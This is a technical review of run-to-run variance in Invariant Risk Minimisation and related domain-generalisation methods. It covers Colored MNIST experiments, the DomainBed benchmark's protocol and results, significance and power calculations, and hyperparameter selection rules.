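Small test problems have known right answers. On Colored MNIST, no predictor that ignores colour can exceed 75% accuracy, so a lower score shows that a run still used colour or learned the digits badly. Some researchers repeated training on such problems and changed only the seed, while others also drew new hyperparameters for every run. IRM looks much more stable when only the seed changes.

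### Ten runs at one chosen setting

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small fully connected network ten times with each method. The table gives each method's mean accuracy and standard deviation in per cent.

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

The model trained without colour serves as a control because it cannot rely on the spurious feature. Its standard deviation of 0.4 points shows how much results vary from learning digits with noisy labels alone. IRM's standard deviation at test is about six times as large. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, and learning the digits accounts for only 0.16 of the 6.25 total variance in IRM's results. The rest probably comes from differences in how far each run stopped using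 colour. Every training step used all the training data, so the order of the examples had no effect.

Kamath and colleagues point out that the original experiment set ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily but chose IRM's by random search using test data. The search selected the combination with the highest minimum accuracy over the two training domains and the test domain. It did not use test accuracy alone because a model that reverses the training correlation between colour and label scores 90% in the test domain, but only 10% in the second training domain. The 2.5 points across these ten runs therefore measure seed variation at a setting already known to work in the test domain, but not how often a search without test data would find such a setting.

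In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues kept these hyperparameters and replaced only the penalty. V-REx reached 68.7 ± 0.9%, about a third of IRM's spread, even though the settings had been tuned for IRM. They also tested a method that minimises the larger of the two training risks and has no invariance penalty. It reached only 22.3 ± 4.6%, a wider spread than IRM's, so large variation between runs on this task is not unique to IRM.

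### A hundred runs with random hyperparameters

Kamath and colleagues wanted a comparison that did not favour IRM through its tuning. They trained each method 100 times and drew new hyperparameters and a new training split every time, using the ranges of the original search:

- between 64 and 511 hidden units per layer;
- a learning rate between about 0.0003 and 0.003;
- a weight between 0.00001 and 0.01 on the penalty for large network weights;
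- for IRMv1, the step at which $\lambda$ rises and its final value.

The experiments used squared loss, so the exact losses from the two-bit analysis serve as targets. In the original setting, IRMv1 clearly outperformed ERM across the 100 runs but fell somewhat short of the digit-only predictor. Its advantage over ERM on this task therefore does not depend on one lucky setting.

Kamath and colleagues then asked which of the 100 models someone without test data would have picked. They ranked the IRMv1 models by the training objective, with $\lambda$ fixed at one million so that the values were comparable. Although many of the models were good, the one with the lowest objective had a test loss notably above 0.5, worse than outputting zero for every image. Overfitting is a likely reason, because a network that memorises the training images achieves a very low objective even if it uses colour.

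They repeated the experiment in their counterexample with 10% digit noise, where theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse than ERM, but the two methods had about the same test loss. For both methods, choosing a model using the training domains gave one about as good as the zero predictor.

The predicted disadvantage became clearer when the greyscale image and the colour entered the network through separate branches, and clearest when the two features also swapped roles, so that colour was the invariant one. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss. The mathematical failure therefore occurs in trained networks, but its size depends on the architecture and the loss.

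Krueger and colleagues ran a larger search on harder variants of the task, in which the training domains also differ in their mix of digits or shades of colour. For each degree of difference, they drew 340 combinations of hyperparameters and counted how many gave test accuracy above 50%. They also required training accuracy to be higher than test accuracy, to exclude models that had learned to predict the opposite of the colour.

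When the domains differed strongly, no combination worked for IRM. V-REx succeeded with 4.4% of combinations when the domains differed in their share of low and high digits, 23.7% when they differed in which individual digits were common, and 2.0% when they differed in shade.

With success rates this low, the outcome of a search depends largely on luck. If 4.4% of combinations work, a search over 20 of them contains at least one success with probability $1-0.956^{20}$, or 59%. At 2.0%, the probability is 33%. Two researchers following the same procedure could easily reach opposite conclusions about the method, even if the seed made no difference at any setting. The selection rule would also have to pick out the successful combination without test data.

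### When the penalty starts

One of the randomly drawn hyperparameters has an especially strong effect. The original schedule starts with a low $\lambda$, close to ordinary training, and then raises it in a single jump. Training ends after 501 steps, whatever state the model has reached.

Krueger and colleagues varied when the penalty weight jumped in IRM and V-REx, lowering the learning rate in proportion to the increase. They found the timing essential for good performance, and the best time was after about 100 passes through the data. Raising the weight on a smooth exponential schedule did significantly worse than a sudden jump, although test accuracy stayed above 50%.

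They explained the best time to raise the penalty by following one network through ordinary training. Within a few passes through the data, its accuracy was about 85% in training and 15% at test, so it was mostly using colour. But its accuracy on greyscale images kept rising, which means it was still learning the shapes of the digits. If the penalty rises before the network has learned useful features, it pushes the network towards a constant output and prevents further learning. If it rises too late, the network has begun to memorise individual images and the penalty has little effect. Long enough ordinary training reduced the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties to near zero, even though neither was part of the loss.

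This account suggests how to choose, without test data, when to raise the penalty. No rule based on colour and digit can exceed 85% accuracy on new examples from the training domains, so a growing gap between accuracy on the training examples and on held-out ones suggests memorisation. Test accuracy was highest when the penalty was raised just as this gap began to widen. Krueger and colleagues drew this pattern from the same Colored MNIST runs that support it, and said it needed testing on another task.

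The timing could also turn a small difference between seeds into a large one. If some runs begin to memorise earlier than others, a jump at a fixed step will come in time for some and too late for others.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested more broadly how results depend on initial training. They ran nine methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx, after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 passes of ordinary training. For each length of initial training, they tried five penalty weights and used test accuracy to choose the weight and the stopping point, which should show every method at its best.

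All nine methods failed at all five penalty weights when no ordinary training came first. Some ordinary training helped, but accuracy did not change consistently as that training got longer, and too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Even with the best length of ordinary training, the methods were less accurate than a network given images without colour. These results fit Chen and colleagues' finding that exhaustive tuning was necessary.

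The next table shows test accuracies from Zhang and colleagues for two starting points, a randomly initialised network and one that had first gone through ordinary training. IGA and Fishr penalise differences between the domains' gradients. CLOvE, like IRM, looks for a representation on which one classifier suits every domain.

| Method | Random start | Start from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
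| IRMv1 | 54.0 ± 2.4 | 68.9 ± 1.1 |
| V-REx | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 69.3 ± 0.7 |
| Fishr | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
| CLOvE | 43.9 ± 4.2 | 63.7 ± 2.5 |
| IGA | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 50.7 ± 4.2 |
| ERM | 27.3 ± 0.4 | 27.3 ± 0.4 |
| Network without colour | 72.1 ± 0.2 | – |

For IRMv1, the better starting point raised the mean by 15 points and more than halved the spread. IGA's mean did not improve, and its spread doubled. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty weight and the number of initial passes by test accuracy here too. They noted that this favours starting from ordinary training, because results from that starting point depend strongly on the number of passes.

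To test whether a good starting point is enough, they also trained a network on images without colour, so that it used only the digit, and then continued training on the coloured images with the largest penalty weight in their search. Test accuracy gradually fell for all six methods tested, including IRMv1, as the networks began to use colour. Every run started at the solution that the methods are supposed to find, so bad initial weights cannot explain this result.

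Zhang and colleagues suggested that the constraint may have other, spurious solutions, or that the penalty may be too weak to enforce it. The second explanation fits this task better. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found the misleading mixed solutions when the digit disagrees with the label less than 7.7% of the time, but the rate in Colored MNIST is 25%. A network that memorises training images weakens the penalty on any task. The same penalty that is too strong for a network starting from random weights can therefore be too weak for one that already has the right solution.

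### A change of scale in a linear problem

*A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) found that IRMv1 could also be unstable in a simple regression problem without a neural network. The problem has two groups of input variables. The first group causes the target, so its relation to the target is the same in every domain. The target influences the second group, and the strength of that relation changes with the amount of noise in each domain. A good invariant predictor uses only the first group.

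Earlier tests of IRM had often set the true regression coefficients to one. Xiao and Madhyastha instead drew the underlying weights from a normal distribution centred on zero and compared two scales, 0.35 and 0.1. They tested each scale on four versions of the problem, with and without a hidden common cause and with two patterns of noise. IRM did better than ERM in all four versions at a scale of 0.35, but worse in all four at 0.1. For ERM, gradient descent performed as well as the exact solution, so the smaller scale did not simply make the problem too hard for gradient descent.

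They suggested that IRM works well when the true coefficients are close to the classifier value of one that IRMv1 fixes in advance. Units may provide part of the explanation. If the target and the model's outputs all shrink by a factor $s$, the squared-error risk shrinks by $s^2$ and the squared gradient by $s^4$:

$$s^2R+\lambda s^4G^2=s^2\big(R+\lambda s^2G^2\big),$$

where $R$ is the risk and $G$ the gradient with respect to the fixed scalar. The penalty then has the effect of one with weight $\lambda s^2$. Going from 0.35 to 0.1 makes $s^2$ about 0.08, so $\lambda$ would have to be about 12 times as large to have the same effect. This calculation is only approximate for their experiment, because the noise did not shrink along with the weights.

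This reversal, which the seed does not cause, shows that a value of $\lambda$ that works on one problem may fail on another that differs only in scale. In a redrawn hyperparameter search, such a difference in scale would change the share of combinations that work.

### Changing only the seed on real images

Comparisons with fixed hyperparameters on real images give a different impression from Colored MNIST. Krueger and colleagues used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They chose the hyperparameters on another image collection and kept them fixed. They ran each method ten times with each of the four domains as the test domain, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

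| Test domain | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 66.46 ± 0.31 | 66.01 ± 0.22 |
| Cartoons | 68.60 ± 0.40 | 68.62 ± 0.36 |
| Sketches | 58.66 ± 0.73 | 58.38 ± 0.60 |
| Photographs | 89.94 ± 0.13 | 89.40 ± 0.18 |

IRM's results varied more than ERM's in three of the four domains, but the differences were small. The penalty weight was only 0.1, compared with at least 100 on Colored MNIST. With such a low weight, IRM is probably close to ordinary training, which would explain both its stability and why its accuracy was similar to ERM's.

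On other data, ordinary training (ERM) itself varies widely. Zhang and colleagues trained each method with five seeds on Camelyon17, where a network must decide whether the centre of a microscope image of tissue contains a tumour. The 302,436 training images come from three hospitals and the 85,054 test images from another, and images differ between hospitals because equipment and procedures do. When hyperparameters were chosen by source validation, test accuracy (± standard deviation) was 66.6 ± 9.8% for ERM and 68.6 ± 6.8% for IRMv1 starting from ordinary training.

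IRMv1's mean is two points higher, but the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(9.8^2+6.8^2)/5}$, or 5.3 points. Five seeds are too few to tell which method is better here, and the results do not suggest that IRMv1 is less stable. Zhang and colleagues also reported that IRMv1's test accuracy changed chaotically with the penalty weight. Seed noise might explain some of that, since results this variable would produce a jagged curve even if the penalty weight had no effect.

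Zhang and colleagues also froze the features that ordinary training had produced and trained only the final layer with IRMv1, V-REx or CLOvE. Under source validation, all three methods reached 69.6 ± 10.5%. Since the mean and spread were the same for all three objectives, the variation probably came from the frozen features. On this dataset, then, how well the features from ordinary training transfer to a new hospital depends on the seed, and adding an invariance penalty afterwards does not correct this.

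In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domains but behave differently in use. Attributing a large seed effect in a new domain to IRM therefore requires a comparison with ERM on the same data, over the same number of seeds.

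### Separating the seed from the hyperparameters

The variance of test accuracy $A$ over repeated searches or random settings has two parts. If $h$ stands for the hyperparameters, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{Var}(A\mid h)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid h]\big).$$

The first part is the average variance between seeds at a fixed setting, and the second is the variance between the mean results of different settings. Suppose half of all settings give 70% on average and the other half 50%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. Rerunning one setting then gives a standard deviation of 2 points, while drawing a new setting for each run gives $\sqrt{4+100}$, or about 10 points.

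The ten original runs estimate seed variance at one favourable setting, where it may be lower than the average over settings. The 100 runs of Kamath and colleagues include variance from both seeds and settings, but with only one run per setting, the two can't be separated. Running ten seeds at each of ten settings would take the same amount of computation and make it possible to separate them. It could also show whether only a few settings are unstable or all of them vary to a similar degree.

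The ± after a result covers only what the experimenters varied, so it leaves out variation caused by differences between experimental set-ups. ERM scored 17.1 ± 0.6% on Colored MNIST in the original experiment and 27.3 ± 0.4% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The ten-point gap is many times either spread, so it cannot be due to the seed. Details such as when training stops may explain it.

The spread on Colored MNIST also depends on how much accuracy a model loses in the test domain by relying on colour. Suppose half of the runs learn the colour rule and half the digit rule. In the standard test domain they score 10% and 75%, a standard deviation of 32.5 points. If colour disagreed with the label in only 30% of the test examples, the same models would score 70% and 75%, a standard deviation of 2.5 points, even though they would still use different features. The 2.5-point spread across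 IRM's original runs therefore cannot be used to predict its spread on photographs or medical images, where the spurious features are unknown and may not reverse. For the same reason, a small spread on a dataset such as PACS does not prove that different seeds lead to the same features.

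## The DomainBed comparison: 58,000 models trained under one protocol

Colored MNIST has a single known spurious feature, unlike ordinary image collections. Before 2020, each paper on domain generalisation tested its method on these collections with its own network, image processing and tuning, so any of these choices could have produced a reported gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote the DomainBed software to hold these choices constant, and used it to train 58,000 models. Their 2021 conference paper compares ERM with 13 other methods, including IRM and V-REx. It replaced a preprint covering nine methods and 45,900 models.

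### The protocol

DomainBed contains seven datasets with 31 domains in all.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 2 | Three strengths of the link between colour and label |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | Six angles of rotation |
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four collections of photographs |
| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product images, real-world photographs |
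| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | Four locations of wildlife cameras |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches |

For each method, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Hold out one domain for testing and train on the dataset's other domains.
2. Split every domain at random into parts of 80% and 20%. The larger parts serve for training and for the final test, the smaller ones for choosing hyperparameters.
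3. Draw 20 combinations of hyperparameters at random and train a model with each.
4. Pick one of the 20 models by the selection rule and record its accuracy in the test domain.
5. Do all of this three times, redrawing every random choice each time.

Each domain serves once as the test domain, and a dataset's score is the average over its test domains. Each published figure is the mean of the three repetitions, with its standard error. Source validation alone requires $14\times31\times20\times3=26{,}040$ models. Leave-one-domain-out validation adds many more, because it also trains models with a second domain held out.

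On the five datasets other than the MNIST variants, every method fine-tunes ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet. During training the software crops and flips the images at random, shifts their colours and turns one in ten grey. The MNIST variants use a small convolutional network and unaltered images.

The search covers the learning rate for all methods and the batch size for all but one. On the larger images it also covers dropout and weight decay. IRM and V-REx have two more hyperparameters: the penalty weight $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 100,000, and the number of steps before the penalty takes full effect, between 1 and 10,000. Both are drawn on a logarithmic scale, so every factor of ten is equally likely. A sixth of the draws therefore have $\lambda$ below 1, where the penalty probably matters little on photographs, and a third have $\lambda$ above 1,000.

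Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether 20 hyperparameter draws were enough by giving ERM 100 draws on PACS. Its accuracy under source validation was 85.2%, compared with 85.5% for the original 20, so the extra draws did not help. This is weaker evidence that 20 draws are enough for IRM, which has a larger space to search. Krueger and colleagues' search on Colored MNIST had shown that working combinations can be rare for invariance penalties, so methods that use them may well gain from more draws even though ERM did not.

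### Accuracy under source validation

The table gives test accuracy in per cent with standard errors for ERM, IRM, V-REx and CORAL. CORAL, the best method on average, makes the mean and covariance of the network's features similar across domains. The bottom row also includes Colored MNIST, where the four methods scored within half a point of one another under this rule.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
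|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 97.9 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 46.4 ± 0.6 | 47.6 ± 1.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 41.5 ± 0.1 |
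| Average of all seven | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

Four of the 13 competitors averaged higher than ERM, and the other nine averaged lower. CORAL had the largest lead, at 0.9 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point and advised practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

Most of IRM's 1.2-point deficit comes from DomainNet, the dataset where its result is least certain. DomainNet counts for a seventh of the average, so the 7.0-point gap there contributes 1.0 point. Over the other six datasets, IRM is only about a quarter of a point behind ERM, and V-REx is 0.1 points ahead of ERM.

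### A published gain that disappeared

Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) is a training method that repeatedly switches off the network's most active features so that it must learn from the others. Its inventors reported 87.8% accuracy on PACS, the highest figure for that dataset in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's survey of the literature. In DomainBed, RSC reached 85.2 ± 0.9%, compared with 85.5 ± 0.2% for ERM. RSC's accuracy fell most on sketches, from 83.4% to 78.2%.

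Network size does not explain the drop, because RSC's inventors had also used ResNet-50. Choosing hyperparameters on the test domain (oracle selection) would not have restored the published figure either, since it gave RSC only 86.2%. Chance could account for much of the drop. The standard error of 0.9 over three repetitions implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between repetitions. If the published figure were one more repetition, it would be 2.6 points above the mean of the other three, and the standard deviation of that difference is $1.6\sqrt{1+1/3}$, or about 1.8 points. The gap is therefore about one and a half standard deviations, which is unremarkable. Differences in tuning or implementation are just as possible, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that their result does not refute the earlier work.

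DomainBed's ERM beat the best competitor found in the literature on three of the four datasets compared, all but PACS: 98.0% to 97.2% on Rotated MNIST, 77.5% to 75.9% on VLCS, and 66.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. Over all four datasets, ERM averaged 81.9% and the best competitors 81.6%, even though the competitor was a different method for each dataset.

### What a larger network adds

ERM did so well partly because some earlier papers used ResNet-18, a smaller network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured this effect by training ERM on the smaller and larger networks, each with and without random alterations to the training images (augmentation). The last column is the plain average of the five datasets.

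| Network | Augmentation | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 57.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |

They reported that the larger network adds 3.7 points on average and augmentation adds 0.5. Those averages include the two MNIST datasets, where neither the network nor the images changed. On the five datasets in the table, the larger network adds about 5.2 points and augmentation about 0.7. Augmentation raises accuracy on TerraIncognita by about five points but lowers it on Office-Home by about one. ImageNet pretraining had already used augmentation, so the networks may have had part of the benefit before the experiment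 began.

None of the 13 competing methods improved on ERM by nearly as much as the change of network did. V-REx's results show the same effect. Krueger and colleagues had published 71.1% for it on PACS, and it scored 84.9% in DomainBed. A paper that compares its new method on ResNet-50 with older ResNet-18 figures will therefore tend to find a gain whether or not the method works.

### Where the spread comes from

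On DomainNet, IRM's standard error of 2.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.8 points between repetitions, while ERM's standard deviation is below 0.2. IRM's mean and standard error are consistent with two repetitions near 31% and one near 39.5%, but also with two near 37% and one near 28%. In the first case, one of the three searches would have found a setting almost as good as ERM.

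IRM was clearly less stable than ERM on DomainNet and probably on Office-Home, but not on every dataset. For two sets of three results from normal distributions with equal variance, the probability that the first sample variance is at least $f$ times the second is $1/(1+f)$. On DomainNet, IRM's error is 2.8 and ERM's is 0.1, so $f=(2.8/0.1)^2=784$ and the two-sided p-value is about 0.003. It stays below 0.01 after allowing for the rounding of ERM's 0.1. On Office-Home, IRM's error is 2.2 and ERM's is 0.3, which gives a p-value of 0.04. On TerraIncognita, ERM's error is the larger, at 1.8 compared with 0.8, but chance easily explains that difference. The test is sensitive to departures from the normal distribution, and a single p-value of 0.04 among seven datasets is weak evidence.

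These standard errors combine the variance between seeds with the variance between hyperparameter draws, and no one can separate the two using the published figures. For a rough comparison on PACS, IRM's spread was below one point in every test domain in Krueger and colleagues' ten runs at one fixed hyperparameter setting, while its standard deviations in DomainBed range from 1.0 to 2.3 points on the same four domains. The experiments also differed in other ways, so redrawing the hyperparameters may not be the only cause of the larger spread.

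The results for individual test domains also help show whether repetitions that do badly in one domain do badly in all of them. If the variation between repetitions were independent across domains, some of it would cancel in the dataset average, and the standard error of that average would be smaller than the average of the domains' standard errors. If a bad repetition were bad in every domain, nothing would cancel, and the two figures would be equal. The table compares both predictions with the reported figures.

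| Method and dataset | Reported standard error | If domains vary separately | If domains vary together |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM on DomainNet | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| V-REx on DomainNet | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| IRM on Office-Home | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| ERM on TerraIncognita | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

IRM's and V-REx's results rose and fell together across the test domains, while ERM's results on TerraIncognita varied almost independently between camera locations. IRM's variation must therefore have come from something the test domains within a repetition shared. The most likely cause is the hyperparameter draws, if each repetition used similar draws for all its test domains. Data splits are a less likely cause, because ERM's repetitions also used new splits and its DomainNet results barely changed.

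Results for other methods support this. IRM and V-REx have different penalties but identical search ranges for $\lambda$ and its starting step, and their means and standard errors on DomainNet are nearly the same. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors, scored just as low (33.3%) with a standard error of only 0.2, so low accuracy alone does not cause a wide spread. Besides IRM and V-REx, only MMD had a standard error above 0.5 on this dataset. MMD penalises differences between the domains' feature distributions, and it scored 23.4 ± 9.5%. Two repetitions near 33% and one near 4% would fit those numbers, so one search may have failed almost completely.

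It is odd that IRM fell behind ERM on DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that most of the methods have settings under which they behave like ERM, so source validation should be able to choose such a setting whenever the penalty does harm. But it can only choose a setting that the search has drawn. The search for ERM tests 20 combinations of learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. For IRM, on average only about three of the 20 draws have $\lambda$ below 1, so only about three combinations of the other hyperparameters are tested with a low $\lambda$. Suppose that one combination in three is good. Each draw then has a 1/18 chance of having both a good combination and a low $\lambda$, and the chance that none of the 20 draws has both is $(17/18)^{20}$, or 32%. About a third of all searches would end with a poor model, and the results would vary widely between repetitions even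 if the seed had no effect at any fixed setting. This would explain both IRM's low mean and its large spread, but confirming it would take several seeds at each setting.

### Testing the gap on DomainNet

A gap of seven points looks decisive next to the differences of one or two points elsewhere in the results. The usual test divides it by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{40.9-33.9}{\sqrt{0.1^2+2.8^2}}=\frac{7.0}{2.8}\approx2.5.$$

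With a large number of repetitions, any $t$ above 1.96 would be significant at the 5% level. With only three, the threshold is higher and depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information about the variance the data contain. When two methods have unequal variances, Welch's approximation gives

$$\nu=\frac{(s_1^2+s_2^2)^2}{s_1^4/(n_1-1)+s_2^4/(n_2-1)},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of repetitions. Nearly all the uncertainty here comes from IRM's three results, so $\nu$ is about 2 and the threshold is 4.30. The gap is not significant, with a p-value of about 0.13. Assuming equal variances would give four degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.78, which the gap also misses, and that assumption is plainly wrong here.

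The 95% confidence interval for the gap is $7.0\pm4.30\times2.8$, which runs from IRM being 5 points better than ERM to 19 points worse. With standard errors like these, only a gap of more than 12 points would have been significant.

### How many repetitions would be enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Suppose IRM's true deficit on DomainNet is 7 points and its true standard deviation is 4.8. Three repetitions of each method would give a significant result only about 30% of the time. Reaching the customary 80% would take about six repetitions.

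Smaller differences need far more. For a difference of $\delta$ points between methods with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the number of repetitions of each method is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2},$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Multiplying the DomainNet standard errors by $\sqrt3$ gives standard deviations of 4.85 and 0.17. For a difference of one point, the benchmark's own yardstick, $n$ comes to about 185. Each repetition trains 20 models for each of six test domains, so 185 repetitions would mean 22,200 models for IRM on this dataset alone, more than a third of what the whole benchmark trained. ERM is so stable that ten repetitions of it would do, with about 190 of IRM.

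Methods with little spread need far fewer repetitions. CORAL and ERM have standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2 on PACS, so about five repetitions of each would be enough to detect a difference of one point. Instability therefore makes a method harder to evaluate as well as riskier to use. Three repetitions are nearly enough for CORAL but give very little information about small differences between IRM and ERM.

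### What "no significant improvement" establishes

Directly after comparing averages over the datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level with the number of trials they ran. This does not hold for every dataset taken separately. On Office-Home, CORAL's lead of 2.2 points over ERM has a $t$ of 5.2 with four degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.007. However, testing 13 competitors on seven datasets makes 91 comparisons, and if no method differed from ERM, about 0.6 of these would be expected to reach a p-value that low by chance. CORAL's lead may be real, but it is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests because it was singled out after seeing all the results.

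A non-significant difference also does not prove that two methods are equal. To show that IRM and ERM are within one point of each other on a dataset, the whole confidence interval for their difference would have to lie between $-1$ and $+1$. On VLCS, where IRM is one point ahead, the interval runs from about 0.8 points worse to 2.8 points better, so the data do not exclude a useful gain of two points. They are evidence against the large and dependable gains that the literature had led readers to expect, because a method that added five points on most datasets would have stood out clearly if its spread were as small as that of most methods in the benchmark.

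Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also limited their own claim. They argued that no experiment can rigorously prove a broad statement such as "this method does not outperform ERM", because it doesn't specify an exact experimental setting. Their finding applies to their datasets, networks and search ranges, and they left readers to judge how relevant that setting is. They also allowed that some competitors might beat ERM with stronger implementations. Every method assumes some kind of invariance that nobody can verify in advance, so its success depends on the problem. They doubted, for instance, that a network trained only on photographs should be able to recognise cartoons. Later studies examined whether invariance can improve results on these datasets at all.

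IRM needs more tuning than ERM, and under this protocol it did not improve results enough to justify the extra work. That is a good reason to start with ERM, whether or not the difference between the two methods is statistically significant. The benchmark cannot show that IRM never helps.

### How papers of 2025 and 2026 use the protocol

DomainBed is still a standard test for new methods, and three repetitions are still common. In *DSP-Reg*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed the original protocol closely, using source validation, random search over DomainBed's ranges and three seeds. Their method penalises network weights whose influence on the loss differs between domains. Their comparison table lists IRM at 33.9 ± 2.8% on DomainNet, exactly the 2021 figure, so that three-repetition result is still used as a baseline.

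Copying a baseline incorrectly can change the result of a significance test. The table by Han and colleagues has the 2021 means for ERM but different errors. On TerraIncognita, it lists 46.1 ± 0.3% instead of 46.1 ± 1.8%. Their own method scores 50.7 ± 0.2% there. If the 0.2 is also a standard error, the lead of 4.6 points has a $t$ of about 13 with the smaller ERM error, which is highly significant, and about 2.5 with the original one, which is not significant.

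Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, also used source validation, with 20 splits into training and validation data and three repetitions of each. They took the figures for IRM and several other baselines from DomainBed or the original papers. They propose an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With ERM as the training objective, accuracy on PACS ranged from 79.9% to 88.2% depending on the optimiser. DomainBed used Adam for every method.

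The selection rule also varies between papers. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the 20 draws and three trials but used oracle selection for their main results. ERM averages 68.7% under oracle selection and 66.6% under source validation, so those results cannot be compared with a table based on source validation. In an experiment reported under both rules, their method with the best setting of one learning rate averaged 70.5% under oracle selection and 66.9% under source validation, which is 1.8 and 0.3 points above DomainBed's ERM under the same rules.

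Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, used source validation and three seeds. However, they tuned their own method's learning rate, weight decay and training length once for each dataset and then kept them fixed. Their error bars therefore leave out the variation from hyperparameter search, which DomainBed's were meant to include. Their method combines several small sub-networks and scored 90.9% on PACS, 7.1 points more than ERM on ResNet-50. The same architecture without the invariance objective scored 89.1%, so the architecture accounts for 5.3 of those points.

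Nguyen and colleagues also list recent figures for IRM and ERM on ResNet-50, some reproduced and some taken from earlier reports. Over PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, ERM averages 59.8%, the same as in 2021, while IRM averages 52.2%, down from 57.3%. On TerraIncognita, IRM's accuracy is 38.7 ± 0.8%, compared with 47.6 ± 0.8% in the original benchmark. This nine-point gap is far larger than either error bar, so IRM's result must have changed because of details of implementation or tuning that stay the same across the three repetitions within one study.

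## Studies of how hyperparameters are chosen without data from the test domain

On Colored MNIST, models that use the colour rule score higher in source validation, so this selection rule excludes the values of $\lambda$ that make IRM work as intended. The reported model can therefore be bad even when a good one was trained during the search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect of the selection rule by applying all three rules to every method in DomainBed. Source validation and oracle selection are applied to the same 20 training runs, so any difference between their results comes only from which model is selected.

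### Colored MNIST under the three rules

The table identifies each test domain by how often the colour rule is right there, and gives accuracy in per cent with standard errors.

| Colour right in test domain | ERM, source | IRM, source | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.7 ± 0.1 | 72.5 ± 0.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 46.7 ± 2.4 | 71.8 ± 0.4 | 72.0 ± 0.1 |
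| 80% | 72.9 ± 0.2 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 51.2 ± 0.3 | 72.9 ± 0.1 | 72.5 ± 0.3 |
| 10% | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 10.2 ± 0.3 | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 23.1 ± 10.7 | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 3.3 |
| Average | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 40.3 ± 4.2 | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 1.2 |

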